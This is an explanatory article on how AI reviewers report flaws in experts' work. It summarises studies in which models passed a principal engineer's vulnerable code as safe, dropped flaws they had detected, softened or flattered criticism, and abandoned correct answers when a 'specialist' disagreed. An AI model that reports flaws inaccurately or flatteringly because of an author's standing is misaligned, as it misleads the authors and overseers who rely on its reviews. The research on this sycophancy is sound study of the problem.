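# How AI reviewers should report flaws in work by human experts

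## What an AI review contains and how an author's standing can change it

An AI review is a large language model's written assessment of a person's work. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The work may be a scientific paper, a change to a program or a student's essay, and its author often knows the subject better than the person who asked for the review. The review is useful only if the model reports the flaws it finds and fairly describes how serious and how certain they are. Researchers have begun to test whether models still do this when the author appears to be an expert.

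A company might send an AI reviewer the same short function twice, saying once that the team's principal security engineer wrote it and once that a newly hired graduate did. The function receives a network message that begins with a number giving its length, and copies that many bytes into a 256-byte block of memory. It never checks that the number is 256 or less, so a longer message overwrites whatever sits next in memory, which is a classic security hole. In a similar example in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the model was given identical code both times, but it passed the principal engineer's version as safe and found the vulnerability in the junior developer's.

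### The five parts of a flaw report

Most of a review's useful content is flaw reports, each making one criticism. A complete flaw report has five parts. The claim is what is wrong, in this example that the function can write past the end of its memory block. The location is where the flaw is, here the line that does the copying. The evidence is whatever lets a reader check the claim, such as a 300-byte message, which would write 44 bytes past the end. Severity is how much the flaw matters. It is high here because anyone able to send a message could crash the program and perhaps take it over. Confidence is how sure the reviewer is. It should also be high, with the reservation that another part of the program, which the reviewer has not seen, might already reject long messages.

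Severity and confidence are easy to confuse. A reviewer can be certain of a spelling mistake and unsure about a gap that would invalidate a proof. If a review says "This may be a small concern", the author can't tell whether it means a small flaw that is certainly there or a large one that is possibly there. Some commercial tools report severity in a separate field. Qodo's code review product, for instance, shows a severity for each finding.

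Checking the location and evidence a review gives helps avoid crediting lucky guesses. A model that correctly calls a function "vulnerable" but points to the wrong line has not found the flaw, though a simple count of verdicts would score it as a success. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) counted an error in a scientific paper as detected only if the review correctly identified both its location and its nature, with a quotation from the review to support the judgement.

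AI reviewers seem to be weak at judging severity, even when the author's standing is not a factor. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that reviewed submissions to AAAI-26, a large AI conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Authors and committee members rated the AI reviews well above human ones at identifying technical errors, but also rated them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 on a scale from −2 to 2. When a review presents minor and major flaws as equally serious, the author has to work out alone which ones matter.

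### Four points at which standing can act

Author standing is any sign of the author's seniority, expertise, record or institution that the reviewer sees. It might be a name on a title page, a job title in a request, or a remark such as "I have worked on this for twenty years". It can affect a review at four points.

An author's standing could conceivably change how thoroughly the model checks the work. A reviewer that expects expert code may never trace the length field to the copy. Alharbi's experiment shows that the wording of a request can affect how many errors a model finds. It used 55 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with 145 errors inserted on purpose so that detection could be scored against a known answer. Two openly downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary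 review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's claims. Neither prestigious nor obscure affiliations changed how many errors they found, but this result covers only these two models, which date from 2024 or early 2025.

Another is whether the model mentions what it found. The AAAI-26 system checked matters such as correctness and significance in separate passes, then compiled a final review. Biswas and colleagues tested it on published papers with planted flaws. Of 154 flaws concerning a paper's significance, the significance pass caught 82 and the final review identified 69, so some flaws the system had detected never reached the reader. The test did not vary the author, so this loss is not evidence of deference to experts. It does show that a system can detect a flaw and then fail to report it. Withholding means leaving out a flaw that the reviewer has detected, or that it would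 report for another author.

An author's standing can also change how severely the model rates the flaw. The model might report the same overflow as a critical vulnerability in the graduate's code and as a hardening opportunity in the principal engineer's.

Finally, an author's standing can change the wording. "A message longer than 256 bytes overwrites adjacent memory" might become "you may wish to consider whether a length check would add further robustness to this elegant function". If the model judged the function unsafe, the second version is softening, which means stating a flaw in weaker, vaguer or more flattering words than the model's assessment supports. A sentence can be polite without softening the flaw if it keeps the claim, location, evidence, severity and confidence intact.

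These failures need different remedies. Training a model to be frank won't help it report a flaw it never noticed, but instructing it to verify the work might. If the model noticed a flaw and withheld it, an auditor may be able to find it in the model's intermediate notes. Softened wording is the most visible failure because the review does mention the flaw, but a busy author may still miss it.

A score alone doesn't show how an author's standing changed a review. Suppose a model gives the same paper 8 out of 10 under a famous name and 6 under an unknown one. With the famous name, the model may have read the paper less closely, noticed a fatal error but left it out, or mentioned the error but judged it minor. The two-point difference would look the same in each case. Equal scores can also hide a difference, because a model can give both versions a 6 but describe the fatal error plainly in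 only one review.

Alharbi's data show that an AI reviewer's score can be a poor guide to how well it checked the paper. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The two models, working only from the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. When they also received the papers' figures, their scores went up and they found fewer of the planted errors.

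### Willingness to flag and ability to tell

Detection also needs to be measured carefully, because a reviewer can catch more flaws simply by complaining more. In a made-up example, an AI reviewer checks 200 functions, 100 with a flaw and 100 without, first with a junior author's name attached and then with a senior author's.

| | Junior author | Senior author |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions flagged, out of 100 | 70 | 50 |
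| Sound functions flagged, out of 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Recall | 70% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 20% |
| Recall minus false positive rate | 30 points | 30 points |
| Precision | 64% | 71% |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports, and the false positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Both fall by 20 points when the author is senior, and the gap between them stays at 30 points. The reviewer flags code less often, but is no better at telling good code from bad.

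The reporting threshold, which is how likely a suspected flaw must be before the reviewer mentions it, has moved. If the model reads a function and estimates a 60% chance of a real flaw, it will report the flaw at a threshold of 50% but not at 70%. Raising the threshold for senior authors therefore removes both true and false accusations. Shahriar and colleagues saw much the same pattern in real models, where false alarms rose and fell almost in step with recall.

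Precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, can mislead here. It is 70 out of 110 for the junior author and 50 out of 70 for the senior one, so the reviewer looks more accurate when it defers. Precision rises because the reviewer drops doubtful cases, including 20 real flaws. Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 100 of 1,000 functions were flawed, and the reviewer flagged the same shares of flawed and sound functions as before, it would raise 430 flags for the junior author, 16% of them correct, and 230 for the senior author, 22% of them correct.

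The 30-point gap between recall and the false positive rate is a rough measure of how well the reviewer tells flawed functions from sound ones. Signal detection theory, which separates this ability from the readiness to say yes, has a more careful measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It converts the two rates into positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. Here d′ is 0.78 for the junior author and 0.84 for the senior author, a difference too small to mean much with 200 functions.

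Other results would suggest other explanations. If the senior name had made the model read more carefully, it might still have caught 70 flaws while its false alarms fell to 20. If the name had made it skim, it might have caught only 50 flaws and still raised 40 false alarms. Actual results are seldom this clear, since a model that skims may also raise fewer false alarms, but the two rates together rule out many explanations that neither can rule out alone. They also show the harm to each author, since the senior author's code ships with 20 more undetected flaws and the junior author has to answer 20 more groundless complaints.

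### Where AI reviewing is in use

Computer science conferences have gone furthest in using AI reviews openly. For AAAI-26, the system that Biswas and colleagues describe wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review, for less than a dollar each. The reviews carried no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. In a survey afterwards, 53.9% of respondents judged them useful and 20.2% did not. AAAI continued the pilot for its 2027 conference, where the AI reviews again carry no ratings, people still make every decision, and human reviewers see the AI review only after they have submitted their own.

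The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set different limits for 2026, assigning each reviewer to one of two policies. One prohibited LLMs altogether. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the text of a review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers found 795 reviews that broke the no-LLM rule and rejected 497 papers submitted by the offending reviewers. Authors could still get AI criticism of their own work before the submission deadline, through a Google tool that ICML offered them. This private feedback covered about 4,500 papers, and no reviewer saw it.

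ICLR, which tested AI feedback to human reviewers in 2025, permits limited AI assistance. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use an LLM to write or edit any part of a review to disclose this and also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, set up an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work with or without an LLM.

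An author's standing has comparatively little chance to affect reviews at these conferences. AAAI (2026) requires double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. This removes the most obvious signs of rank, but reviewers can still sometimes identify an author. AAAI lets authors post the same paper publicly under their own names, and the checks on the AAAI-26 reviews found several submissions that revealed their authors through acknowledgements or links.

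Code review has no such custom. Programmers propose a change through a pull request, which contains the altered code and a title and description they write themselves. Shahriar and colleagues note that two review tools, PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, give the model those titles and descriptions along with the code. GitHub's Copilot code review also reads the pull request's metadata with the changes. If a contributor's description mentions ten years of maintaining the module, the model therefore receives that information too, even if nobody meant it to affect the review. Teachers also use language models to grade student work, and an essay may come with the student's name, course level or an earlier mark.

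### Halo effect, authority bias and sycophancy

The halo effect occurs when a reviewer rates work more highly because of a good impression of its author. Shahriar and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who showed that military officers rated physically attractive soldiers as more intelligent and more dependable. Authority bias is giving a claim more weight than the evidence warrants because of who makes it. A reviewer shows authority bias if it relies on the principal engineer's job title to accept the claim in the description that another module already checks message lengths.

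Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm or flatter people instead of being accurate or giving needed correction. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions. The user gives a cue, which can be as simple as presenting themselves as an expert; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift weakens accuracy, scrutiny or correction. Warmth and politeness alone do not qualify. The test requires a cue from the user, so it fits cases where an expert asks for comments on their own draft. If a user asks for a review of a paper by a famous person they don't know, and the review is lenient, this is better described as a halo effect.

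Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, who readily applied the term to flattery and unwarranted praise but were divided over softened feedback and avoided criticism. Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers. Of these, 44 dealt with models that openly side with a user's factual or logical error, and only one dealt with models that quietly defer or lower their standards because of assumptions about the user's competence or status.

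## Whether an author's expertise should count as evidence about a flaw

This kind of quiet deference is a failure only if the author's standing should not affect the review, and there are serious arguments on both sides. On one view, every author should get the same report on the same work. On the other, a specialist's record is evidence, and a reviewer that ignores it will misjudge how often its own criticisms are right. The reviewer can resolve much of this conflict, but not all of it, by judging how likely a criticism is to be right separately from deciding whether to mention it.

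### The same report for every author

The impartiality argument starts from the fact that a flaw belongs to the work. The function described earlier writes past the end of its memory block when it receives a 300-byte message, no matter who wrote the function. Identical texts contain identical flaws, so a reviewer who reports different flaws depending on the author is responding to something besides the work. Scientific publishing already has a norm against this. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes review bias as a breach of impartiality, which means applying the same criteria in the same way to every submission.

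An expert's mistake can also do more harm than a novice's. A mistake in a student's exercise usually stays in the exercise, but other teams may copy a principal engineer's function into a dozen programs, and junior colleagues may learn from it. People are less likely to catch the engineer's mistake, because they trust the engineer's reputation. An AI reviewer that trusts it too adds little to the checks people have already made.

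Experts can also make good use of blunt criticism, and they have less need than novices to be protected from criticism that may be wrong. The principal engineer can read "a 300-byte message writes 44 bytes past the end" and, within a minute, either fix the function or point to the module that rejects long messages. The newly hired graduate may not know that module exists, and could spend a day rewriting code that was already correct.

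OpenAI's published norms tend to support this view. The company's Model Spec describes publicly how OpenAI wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and that they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". By that standard, a user could openly ask for only encouragement, but a job title in the prompt is not an instruction and should not make the model less objective. The model has more freedom to adjust its tone to the context. The Spec also has norms against sycophancy. The Decoder quoted OpenAI as saying in early 2025 that it wanted models to be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

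The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

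None of this fully settles the question. Truthfulness about uncertainty could require a model to sound less sure when it criticises an expert, if such criticisms are wrong more often. Models also don't always follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering the whole document. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the more recent GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. These figures cover the Spec as a whole, so a model could do better or worse on candour alone.

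### Expertise as evidence

When a reviewer finds an apparent error in a specialist's work, the specialist may have made a mistake, or the reviewer may have missed something, such as a convention of the field, a result proved ten pages earlier or a constraint set elsewhere in the program. A first-year student who thinks they have found a contradiction in a standard textbook would be wise to reread the page before writing to the publisher, because misreadings by first-year students are more common than contradictions in standard textbooks.

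Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how large this effect should be. In a made-up example, a reviewer's check catches 60% of real flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound passages. Flaws occur in 10% of the novice's passages and 4% of the expert's. The table shows the results for 1,000 passages by each author.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
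| Flawed passages | 100 | 40 |
| Flawed passages that the check flags | 60 | 24 |
| Sound passages that the check flags | 90 | 96 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 40% | 20% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The check is six times as likely to flag a flawed passage as a sound one (60% against 10%), so by Bayes' rule a flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by six. The novice's odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a 40% probability. The expert's rise from 1:24 to 6:24, which is 20%. The check is equally good for both authors, and the results differ only because flaws were more common in the novice's work.

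A reviewer that ignored this and claimed 40% confidence for every author would be badly calibrated. At that confidence, 48 of its 120 flags against the expert's passages should be right, but only 24 would be. This is a real drawback of treating the authors identically, and the impartiality argument does not rebut it if the 4% figure is correct.

The gap could be even wider, because experts tend to work on harder material. If the check caught only 40% of the flaws in the expert's passages and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound ones, a flag would be right about 8% of the time. But the reviewer should then be less sure because the material is difficult, which it can often see from the passage itself, and it should be just as unsure when a novice tackles the same problem.

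Bayes' rule supports only limited deference: the reviewer can weigh the expert's judgement along with its own reasons, but not let it replace them. In the example, the flag still raises the chance of a flaw in the expert's passage from 4% to 20%. If the expert's judgement replaced the reviewer's reasons, no flag could count against an expert, and there would be no point in running the check.

### Confidence and the decision to report

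A flag with a one in five chance of being right can be worth reporting, depending on what the author gains from a true flag and loses to a false one. Suppose catching a real flaw now saves 20 hours of later repair, while checking a false alarm takes the author one hour. If p is the chance that the flag is right, reporting it saves time on average when 20 × p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

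Both flags are well worth reporting, since each one saves the novice 7.4 hours on average and the expert 3.2. If the reviewer suppressed all 120 flags on the expert's 1,000 passages, the expert would avoid 96 hours of false alarms but face 480 hours of repairs. Given these hours per false alarm and repair, suppressing the flags would be better only if the expert's flaw rate fell below about 0.8%. The reviewer should therefore use the expert's record to adjust its stated confidence, but still report the flag.

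The decision can change with how much harm a false alarm does and how much harm reporting a real flaw prevents. Reporting is worthwhile when the probability that the flaw is real exceeds the first amount divided by the sum of the two.

| Hours saved by a real flaw | Hours lost to a false alarm | Reporting threshold | Novice's flag (40%) | Expert's flag (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.8% | Report | Report |
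| 20 | 8 | 28.6% | Report | Leave out |
| 2 | 1 | 33.3% | Report | Leave out |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Leave out | Leave out |

The author's standing should affect whether a reviewer reports a flag only when a false alarm does between a quarter and two-thirds as much harm as reporting a real flaw prevents. Below that range the reviewer should report both flags, and above it neither. Serious flaws in work that the author can quickly recheck fall well below the range. Flags more likely to fall within it are those about minor issues, such as a possibly redundant line of code, and those that trigger something expensive, such as halting a product release.

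The table assumes that both authors lose the same number of hours to a missed flaw or a false alarm, which conflicts with the impartiality argument. If other teams have copied the expert's function, catching the flaw might save 60 hours instead of 20. If the expert can also dismiss a false alarm in half an hour, the threshold for mentioning the flaw drops to 0.8%, compared with 28.6% for a novice graduate who loses eight hours to each false alarm. On these figures, the reviewer should be more willing to mention a doubtful flaw to the expert than to the novice, even though a flag on the expert's work is half as likely to be right, which is the opposite of what deferential reviewers do.

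False alarms do more harm as they accumulate. An author who receives 50 flags at 20% confidence can expect about 40 to be false, and may stop reading before the tenth. The reviewer can start with the flags that matter most, judged by how likely and how serious each flaw is, which is better than dropping flags because of the author's reputation.

If the AI reviewer and its reader both adjust for an author's expertise, they count it twice. Suppose the reviewer lowers its confidence from 40% to 20% because the author is an expert, and the editor who receives the review, also knowing who the author is, applies the same discount again. That would lower the figure to about 9%. The reviewer can prevent this by saying what its figure already includes. It could also report only the strength of the evidence, for instance that flawed passages trigger this check six times as often as sound ones, and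 let the reader judge how likely a flaw was to begin with. Every author would then get the same wording, consistent with the impartiality argument, and no one would have to assume that experts and novices make equally many mistakes. But many readers would find "six times as often" harder to use than "20%".

### What a direct check does to the argument

The author's record soon stops mattering when the reviewer can test a suspected flaw. Suppose the reviewer writes a test that sends a 300-byte message and looks for changes in the neighbouring memory. If such tests detect 95% of real overflows and wrongly flag one sound function in 1,000, independently of the first check, a positive result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 950.

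| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw after the first flag | 40% | 20% |
| After a test that exposes the flaw | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| After a test that finds nothing | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Before the test, the probability of a flaw differed by 20 percentage points between the two authors. Afterwards it differs by two points at most, and the right decision is the same for both. If wrong decisions do the same harm as before, the reviewer should report the flaw if the test exposes it and stay silent if the test finds nothing. Similarly, if a theorem is stated for all even numbers and a counterexample shows that it fails for 14, it is false regardless of the prizes its author has won.

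Even then, expertise matters a little, because a test may not reflect how the code is used. The function may overflow when tested alone but never receive a long message in practice, and an experienced engineer is more likely to have arranged that deliberately. This is a reason for the reviewer to look at the rest of the program, or to say that it hasn't seen it, but not to drop a flaw it has just demonstrated.

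AI models do not reliably let direct evidence take over in this way. In an experiment, *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave models a figure for how often something happens, from a more or less reliable source, and then showed them actual outcomes. An ideal Bayesian would discount an unreliable source from the start and drop its figure once the outcomes contradicted it. Llama-3.1-8B did neither, and Gemma-3-12B discounted the figure but did not drop it. Qwen3-32B did both, though after sixteen observations it still gave the unreliable source's figure a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.83 for a reliable source's. These are fairly small models and the task is very different from code review, but a reviewer that behaved like Llama-3.1-8B could run a test, see the overflow and still rely on the engineer's title.

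### How much a credential is worth

The 4% in the example was the true rate of flaws in a known expert's work. A reviewer seldom knows that rate. Usually it has only a statement that the author is an expert, which it often can't verify. If half of the people who claim to be experts are, and the rest make as many mistakes as novices, 7% of their passages are flawed and a flag is right 31% of the time, which is closer to the 40% for novices than to the 20% for experts.

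Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. A distinguished cardiologist may be a beginner at statistics, so the reviewer should treat a suspected error in the regression in the cardiologist's paper as roughly as likely to be real as one in a novice's. The track record of the work itself is often better evidence. A function that has handled long messages in daily use for ten years has a good record that a function rewritten last night lacks, even if the same principal engineer is responsible for both.

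Even an honest estimate of how often experts err can be too low, because it may come from earlier reviews that were lenient toward experts. Suppose experts and novices both make mistakes in 10% of their passages, but past reviewers reported 60% of the novices' flaws and only 24% of the experts'. Those reviewers would have reported flaws in 6% of novices' passages and 2.4% of experts'. A model that learned from their reviews would estimate that experts make only 40% as many mistakes as novices. If it then reviewed experts more leniently, its reviews would add to the evidence for that estimate.

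Models' beliefs about prestige appear to be exaggerated. In an audit of how prestige affects AI peer review, Howell and colleagues had an OpenAI model invent CVs for fictional academics at famous and little-known universities. The CVs overstated real differences between the two groups and, for tenure, reversed the national pattern. This makes it risky to assume that the model has an accurate expectation of how many mistakes a Harvard author makes, although the CVs don't show what that expectation is.

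In the worked example, overestimating the expert's reliability would do harm. If the reviewer thought that 0.5% of the expert's passages were flawed, when the truth was 4%, a correct use of Bayes' rule would put the chance that its flag was right at 2.9%. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the reviewer would leave the flag out, and the author would never learn of a problem that had a 20% chance of being real.

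### Whether models weigh sources or try to please

If expertise can be evidence, a model that gives way to an expert may be trying to please them or may be handling evidence badly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They use "in-context updating" to mean that a model revises its answer because of information it receives during an interaction. They argue that such updating is ordinary and useful, and that a model that adopts a user's false belief is usually doing too much of it.

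Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and kept only the questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added to each question a claim supporting the wrong answer that another model found most plausible, and varied who made the claim. The models followed false claims from users, but they followed those from experts, reference works and independent sources that agreed with each other far more often. They also followed false claims much more often when the source was described as having been more accurate in the past. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's.

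The researchers also varied the audience, telling the models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, which is hard to explain if the models were mainly seeking the user's approval. However, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which suggests that it made some difference that the claim came from the user.

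So models respond to the apparent quality of a source, as the evidential argument recommends, though not necessarily by the right amount. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) had five models answer 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. A second assistant then disagreed without giving a reason. When the researchers described this assistant as a specialist, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers, compared with 10.0% when the assistant was anonymous.

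Tang and Lin calculate when changing answers improves a model's overall accuracy. A model that starts at 90% accuracy has nine right answers for every wrong one, so revising helps only if the model is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. None of the five models was selective enough when an expert disagreed, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points. The word "specialist" did not always contribute to the drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.4 points more accurate when the dissenter was labeled a specialist than when it was anonymous, and the label made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy.

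The test is somewhat harsh, because the second assistant always contradicted the model's first answer. If the model was right 90% of the time, the "specialist" was wrong 90% of the time, and the model had no way of knowing that. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) has a similar problem. In one of its experiments, models saw the unanimous opinion of nine others, which was right only half the time. On one set of questions, they followed the wrong opinion in 36.5% of cases when it came from human experts and 16.0% when it came from other language models. A sensible person who knew nothing else about the nine might well trust the experts more too. Both experiments show that the label strongly affects models' answers, but neither can establish how much trust it deserved.

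Tang and Lin's cleanest comparison avoids part of this problem by giving the specialist and the anonymous assistant the same two-sentence argument. The specialist label still made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change their answers more often, by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The average increase was 2.0 points for four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. Because the models had both the argument and the excerpt, they could judge the point themselves, and the label could add little useful information.

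Making models harder to sway can also make them less responsive to good corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus's lower rate was not entirely a strength, because half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Opus was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Instructions that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources. An AI reviewer with similar instructions might resist a famous author's bluster but also reject the same author's correct explanation of why the code is safe.

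Giving way to users and updating on reliable sources also seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers identified 1,000 of the billions of weights as especially important for giving way to users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of updating on reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

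The implications for reviews are less clear, because all of these experiments concern factual questions, where the model either changes its answer or keeps it. Overpraising a person's work is a different behaviour, called feedback sycophancy, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that it depends on the same mechanism. A model trained to stand by its factual answers might therefore still tell a senior author that a flawed draft is excellent. Shapira and colleagues also leave open how much weight a claim of expertise should get, because they think it depends on the model's intended role and the stakes.

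## Whether criticism of experts should be worded more gently

A common view is that a reviewer should give every author the same criticism but adapt the wording to the person, because wording can affect whether the author fixes the flaw. For example, a principal engineer might dismiss a blunt comment about a memory overflow but act on a tactful one.

### Why an expert might reject blunt criticism

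In research on politeness, "face" is the value people draw from their self-image in dealings with others, an idea the sociologist Erving Goffman described in 1955. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later distinguished positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish to be free of imposition. Criticism threatens both, because it implies that the work is worse than its authors hoped and that they should change it. Experts may have more to lose than novices, since their reputation depends on being right about this kind of work. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to define sycophancy as protecting users' face too much, either by affirming them or by not challenging them.

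Some evidence suggests that experts take correction badly. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability* describes six studies, including some of chief financial officers' forecasts of stock market returns and Major League Baseball umpires' calls. After learning they were wrong, experts were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions. This supports the worry behind the tact view, but it doesn't show that gentler wording would have helped.

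Other evidence suggests that experts want criticism more than novices do. In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011) asked 87 undergraduates in French classes to rate, on a seven-point scale, an instructor who emphasised what students did well and one who emphasised their mistakes and how to fix them. Advanced students gave the instructor who focused on mistakes 5.45 and the other 4.25. Beginners rated them almost equally, at 4.92 and 4.96. Finkelstein and Fishbach propose that praise persuades novices that a goal is worth pursuing, while experts are already committed and use criticism to judge how far they still have to go.

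An advanced French student has much less to lose than a professor whose published theorem is in doubt, so this result may not extend to eminent authors. The two findings are also compatible, since Finkelstein and Fishbach studied constructive criticism, which came with a way to improve. Experts may welcome that and still resent being told only that they were wrong.

### What helped people act on criticism

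Experiments with students give a better idea of which kinds of tact work. In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and White undergraduates detailed, largely negative feedback from a White reviewer on an essay. Some students received only the criticism, others also received general praise, and a third group also read that the reviewer had high standards and believed the student could meet them. The researchers expected that Black students might otherwise put the criticism down to racial bias.

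Black students were less likely to suspect bias and more motivated to revise when the criticism came with a message about high standards and an assurance that they could meet them. Praise did no better than criticism alone. In a second experiment, mentioning high standards without the assurance was not enough either.

*Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested the same idea in classrooms. Teachers marked seventh-grade essays as usual, with comments such as "unclear" and "wrong word", and the researchers attached one of two notes at random. One note only described the comments as feedback. The other read, in part, "I have very high expectations and I know you can reach them". According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, the second note raised the share of White students who revised their essays from 62% to 87%, and the share of African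 American students from 17% to 72%. In a second experiment, it also improved the final drafts.

This strongly supports the claim that delivery matters, but the note explained why the teacher had made the comments without softening them. The praise that Cohen and colleagues tried is closer to what people usually mean by softening criticism, and it didn't work.

Most experts would probably find it condescending if an AI reviewer expressed confidence in their ability to meet its standards. They are also likely to suspect that the reviewer has misread their work. To earn their trust, the reviewer could show the evidence for its criticism and say which parts of the work it hasn't seen. Both would also make its report of the flaw more complete.

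### Whether gentle corrections get through

Language models often soften a correction in ways that those teachers did not. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models respond to requests containing a false statement. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into 537 false statements and put each one to the models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five openly downloadable ones, including two versions of Qwen 3.5.

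Each statement appeared in three kinds of request. A user who gave no background asked whether it was true, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources related to it, and a professor of the subject asked for related academic papers. The student and the professor sometimes named a source for the statement, such as a textbook, a friend or, in the professor's case, their own research. Neither asked for a fact check, so if the model pointed out the error, it did so unprompted.

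The researchers then labelled four types of phrase in the replies.

| Type of phrase | Example from a reply |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" |

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did most of the labelling. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of two native speakers of each language, though it was least reliable on indirect pushback.

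The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors. In 29.4% of all these replies, or about 45% of those that pushed back, they combined pushback with praise or confirmation of the false statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two most often, in 60.1% of its replies. Most models tended to put the affirmation first, so a reader who stopped early could get the wrong impression.

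Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back explicitly refuted the claim. Students seemed to receive explicit refutations more often than professors did, although the researchers state this cautiously. The requests also differed, since the professor asked for academic papers and the student asked for study resources. A model might be gentler with professors, or it might treat a request for papers as a sign that the claim is an open research question. Models also pushed back less when a false statement came from a textbook than when it came from a friend.

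To learn what readers take from such replies, the researchers recruited 300 people online, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each person read five replies to the student's request. Depending on the group, the replies refuted the false statement explicitly, pushed back only indirectly, affirmed the statement before pushing back indirectly, or only affirmed it. Participants believed they were judging the quality of the suggested search terms. They rated the accuracy of each statement before and after reading the reply.

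Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Even then, they did not rate the statement as inaccurate most of the time.

| Ratings that called the false statement inaccurate after the reply | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback only | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

One reason may be that the correction was hard to find. The models' replies to students and professors averaged 46.7 lines, of which usually only two or three contained any pushback.

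Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly changed beliefs significantly. These speakers were more educated on average and saw a partly different set of topics, so the cause may not be language or culture. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the bluntest wording is always the clearest.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate directness. The researchers chose real replies instead of rewriting one reply in four ways. The explicit replies contained several refuting phrases, while the indirect ones had pushback on at most two lines, so part of the difference may come from how much pushback people saw. The participants were also looking for search terms in somebody else's conversation. An author reading a review of their own paper knows the subject and is looking for criticism, so they would probably notice more.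 But an author who is confident that the paper is correct may be quick to read "some would see this as an oversimplification" as a difference of opinion.

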